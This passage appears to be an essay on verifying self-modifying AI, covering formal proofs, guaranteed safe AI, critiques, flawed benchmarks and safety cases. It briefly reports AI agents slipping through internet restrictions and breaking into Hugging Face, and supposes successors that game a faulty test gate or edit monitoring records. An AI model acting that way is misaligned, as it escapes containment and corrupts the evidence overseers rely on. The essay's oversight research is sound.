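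Suppose a customer asks the company to erase her medical records, and the archive holds the last copy. Keeping the file may harm her, and deleting it may harm a doctor who needs it next year. The rule about last copies avoids this conflict by letting the owner's request decide, and it is easy to check because it leaves out nearly everything that makes harm complicated.

A definition of harm also needs a baseline. One option is to limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, gives this as an example of a specification the programme wants to express. A ban on causing any death would forbid a medicine that saves a hundred patients and kills one who would otherwise have lived. Comparing total deaths with and without the medicine would permit it, but the same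 rule would let a medical robot watch a patient die when it could easily have called an ambulance, since the patient would have died without the robot too.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring a system to satisfy several specifications at once, so that a mistake in one matters less. They also suggest using a probability distribution over specifications. However, adding specifications forbids more harmless actions. Somebody also has to choose the acceptable level of risk, and Ammann considers it an open social problem who may make that choice on behalf of the people affected.

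### Proofs about neural networks

Even when a specification is exact, it is hard to prove that a system meets it if a neural network makes the decisions. The usual approach is to choose a limited property, for example that small changes to the input never push the output past a certain value, and to calculate the range of values that each number inside the network can take.

A neural network takes two inputs, x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron outputs x − y and another outputs x + y − 1, except that each outputs 0 if its result is negative. Both outputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7. If the network subtracts the second from the first, the ranges alone show that the answer lies between −0.4 and 0.4. But x cancels, so the answer is 1 − 2y, which always lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the specification requires the answer to stay below 0.3, the network meets it, but a method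 that uses only the ranges can't prove this.

The ranges become looser with each layer because the method doesn't track how the numbers depend on one another. A more exact method separately checks each combination of neurons being on (giving a positive output) or off. If the input range allows 300 neurons to be either on or off, there may be 2^300 combinations, far too many to check. Practical verifiers combine the two methods and split the problem into cases only where the ranges are too loose.

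Such a proof also covers only the stated property. Suppose a network in the archive program recognises scanned contracts. One could try to prove that brightening a particular scan by 1% won't change the result. But it is much less clear how to state that the network recognises all contracts, because no formula defines what a contract looks like.

For networks that control machines, researchers often look for a certificate, such as the supermartingales that Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues trained for systems with two state variables. In May 2026, Ammann called this approach promising because checking a certificate takes far less computation than finding one. Her example was a network that keeps a power grid stable, for which a direct proof may be infeasible. Results for language models are weaker. Scrivens's check on GPT-2 covered only how well the model predicts text, and it relied on an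 estimated constant.

Another approach is to move part of what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify that code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach in its research agenda and explains its limits with an analogy. A physicist can usually write a program for a method she discovered for steering rockets, but not for the way she recognises her mother's face. An AI that could act only through verified code would therefore lose some of its abilities. Verified code might still be enough for the archive program, whose deletions need only a small routine that counts copies.

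### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues combine these ideas in a general proposal called *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be an absolute proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues allow an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing power grows.

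Some researchers compare AI with bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. These researchers think AI needs a similar advance in theory, because tests alone can't justify enough confidence. For example, OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day.

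The world model has to allow for everything that could really happen, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what will. The designers should therefore allow too many possibilities rather than too few. For the archive program, they might assume only that each disk's daily risk of failure is between 0 and 1 in 5,000, and that at most one building burns down at a time. A proof that holds for all these possibilities remains correct if the true risk is 1 in 20,000. But the model must also be narrow enough to permit a proof. If it allows every disk in the world to fail on the same day, no program satisfies the specification.

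Researchers could train an AI to produce the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that keep refining a predictive model while they build a simplified version of it for formal analysis. Early results suggest that researchers can measure the error this simplification introduces. But accuracy on past data does not show that a model is safe to rely on. A model that leaves out fires predicts the state of the disks correctly on 99,999 days out of 100,000. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) also concludes that predictive accuracy does not show that a world model is safe, and warns that the model's errors can persist through updates.

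In the best-known criticism, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This protected the mission against bugs in the code, but not against a defective transistor or a rough landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

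Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting in general whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. A map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same detail would need about 1.4 million petabytes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also considers this kind of modelling far beyond present biology, though he supports using AI to write verified software.

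A commenter on Dickson's post replied that he had attacked a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. This is a good reply for known dangers and for the archive program's similarly narrow rule, but a new virus wouldn't be on the list. Dickson also reads the proposal as promising a zero failure rate, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow bounds on a probability. His main objection still applies to these bounds because they also depend on a world model.

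Other defenders say that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that proofs are easy, and that AI will soon make it possible to produce such proofs with little effort. Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but expects it to help much less with models and specifications, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. If it takes a superhuman AI to produce those models and specifications, they will come too late to make that AI safe.

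He also points out that even when a proof is correct, the owner of a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether her machine matches the one the proof describes, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less evidence. With a self-modifying system, the question arises again after every modification, because someone has to make sure that the version now running is the one that passed the gate.

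### The state of the work in 2026

The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British agency ARIA that Dalrymple first directed and Ammann now leads. Its 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so paying for specialised ones no longer made sense. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for specialised models into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

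According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has also narrowed its first applications, cancelling a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's ideas is a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. This idea has a good precedent, because verified components such as the seL4 kernel have already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

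ARIA gives speed and urgency as its reasons, not Dickson's objections. But software is also where those objections are weakest, because a program's surroundings are largely other programs. Two further points in Ammann's plan match Dickson's. The plan lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question. It also predicts that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

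### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Unlike a proof, a test on real disks and processors needs no model of them, and it would have exposed several of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. But the conclusion still depends on assumptions, including that later conditions will resemble those of the test.

The test itself may also be faulty. One of the two specification bugs was in a test of this kind. Chapar's developers had written a program in which one user uploads a photo and then announces it. A check was supposed to confirm that anyone who saw the announcement could also see the photo, but it mistakenly read the announcement again instead of the photo, so it always passed. The medical deepfake detector's acceptance test had a similar fault and passed every proposal.

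A gate can register a false improvement even if only some of its benchmark's answers are wrong. Suppose 10% of the tasks in a coding benchmark reject every correct solution and accept a particular wrong one. An agent that solves 80% of all tasks correctly, and never gives those wrong solutions, scores 72%. A successor with the same ability that has learned to give the accepted wrong solution on all of these tasks scores 82%. The gate registers a gain of ten points, although the successor now gives wrong answers to tasks that its predecessor solved.

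More testing makes this worse because it strengthens the gate's evidence for a difference in scores that is real but unrelated to ability. An error budget doesn't protect against this either, since it limits only errors due to chance. In the formula above, a faulty benchmark contributes to a, the doubt about shared assumptions, which more trials cannot reduce.

A benchmark without errors may still measure the wrong property. Testers could correctly count the files that remain on the archive's disks but never try to open one. A successor that saves space by compressing files into a format no other program can read would then get a perfect score. To find such gaps, testers have to compare the scores with something outside the benchmark, for instance by asking employees to retrieve a random sample of old files. They would need to repeat this as the system changes, because a successor may fail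 in ways that earlier versions never did.

### Safety cases

Neither method can do without assumptions, so engineers in some safety-critical industries write them down and defend them in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence or a stated assumption.

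For the archive program, the main claim might be that the risk of losing a last copy in the next ten years is below 0.1%. A proof could support the claim that the storage routine is careful, and maintenance records could support the claim about disk failures. Testing the checker with deliberately bad proposals could support the claim that it works. The case would also have to include the assumption that no fire destroys all the disks. A reviewer who knows that the disks are all in one building could then object before anyone relies on the proof.

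Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. It has published sketches of safety cases and expects a full one to run to hundreds of pages.

In September 2026, OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models because an agent had slipped through a gap in its internet restrictions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This is earlier than a check before release, which makes sense if a model can cause harm during training. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous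 as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it had also stopped assuming that isolated environments alone would contain its most capable models. In December, it proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards at each new capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary,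 notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

These reviews cover one model or one stage at a time. A case for a chain of modifications would need a broader main claim, about every successor that the gate could accept within a stated horizon. It would also need a single limit on total risk, because the small risks accepted in separate reviews add up.

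The case would also have to state when each assumption expires. In the archive program, a proof about a fixed checker holds until someone replaces the checker, the estimate of disk failures may hold for a year, and test results for a storage routine hold only until the next modification changes it. For each, the case should specify a measurement that would reveal a problem and require the system to stop modifying itself until people have revised the argument. The monitoring belongs in the protected verification layer, because a successor that could edit the disk records could also make an outdated assumption still look true.

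Reviewers can read a document of several hundred pages before a training run that lasts months, but they can't read 500 such documents in a weekend. If a system modifies itself that quickly, people must approve in advance a case that covers every change the gate may accept, and any proposal outside it has to wait for review. The system could draft revisions to the case itself, but its blind spots might then affect both its successor and the argument for trusting that successor.
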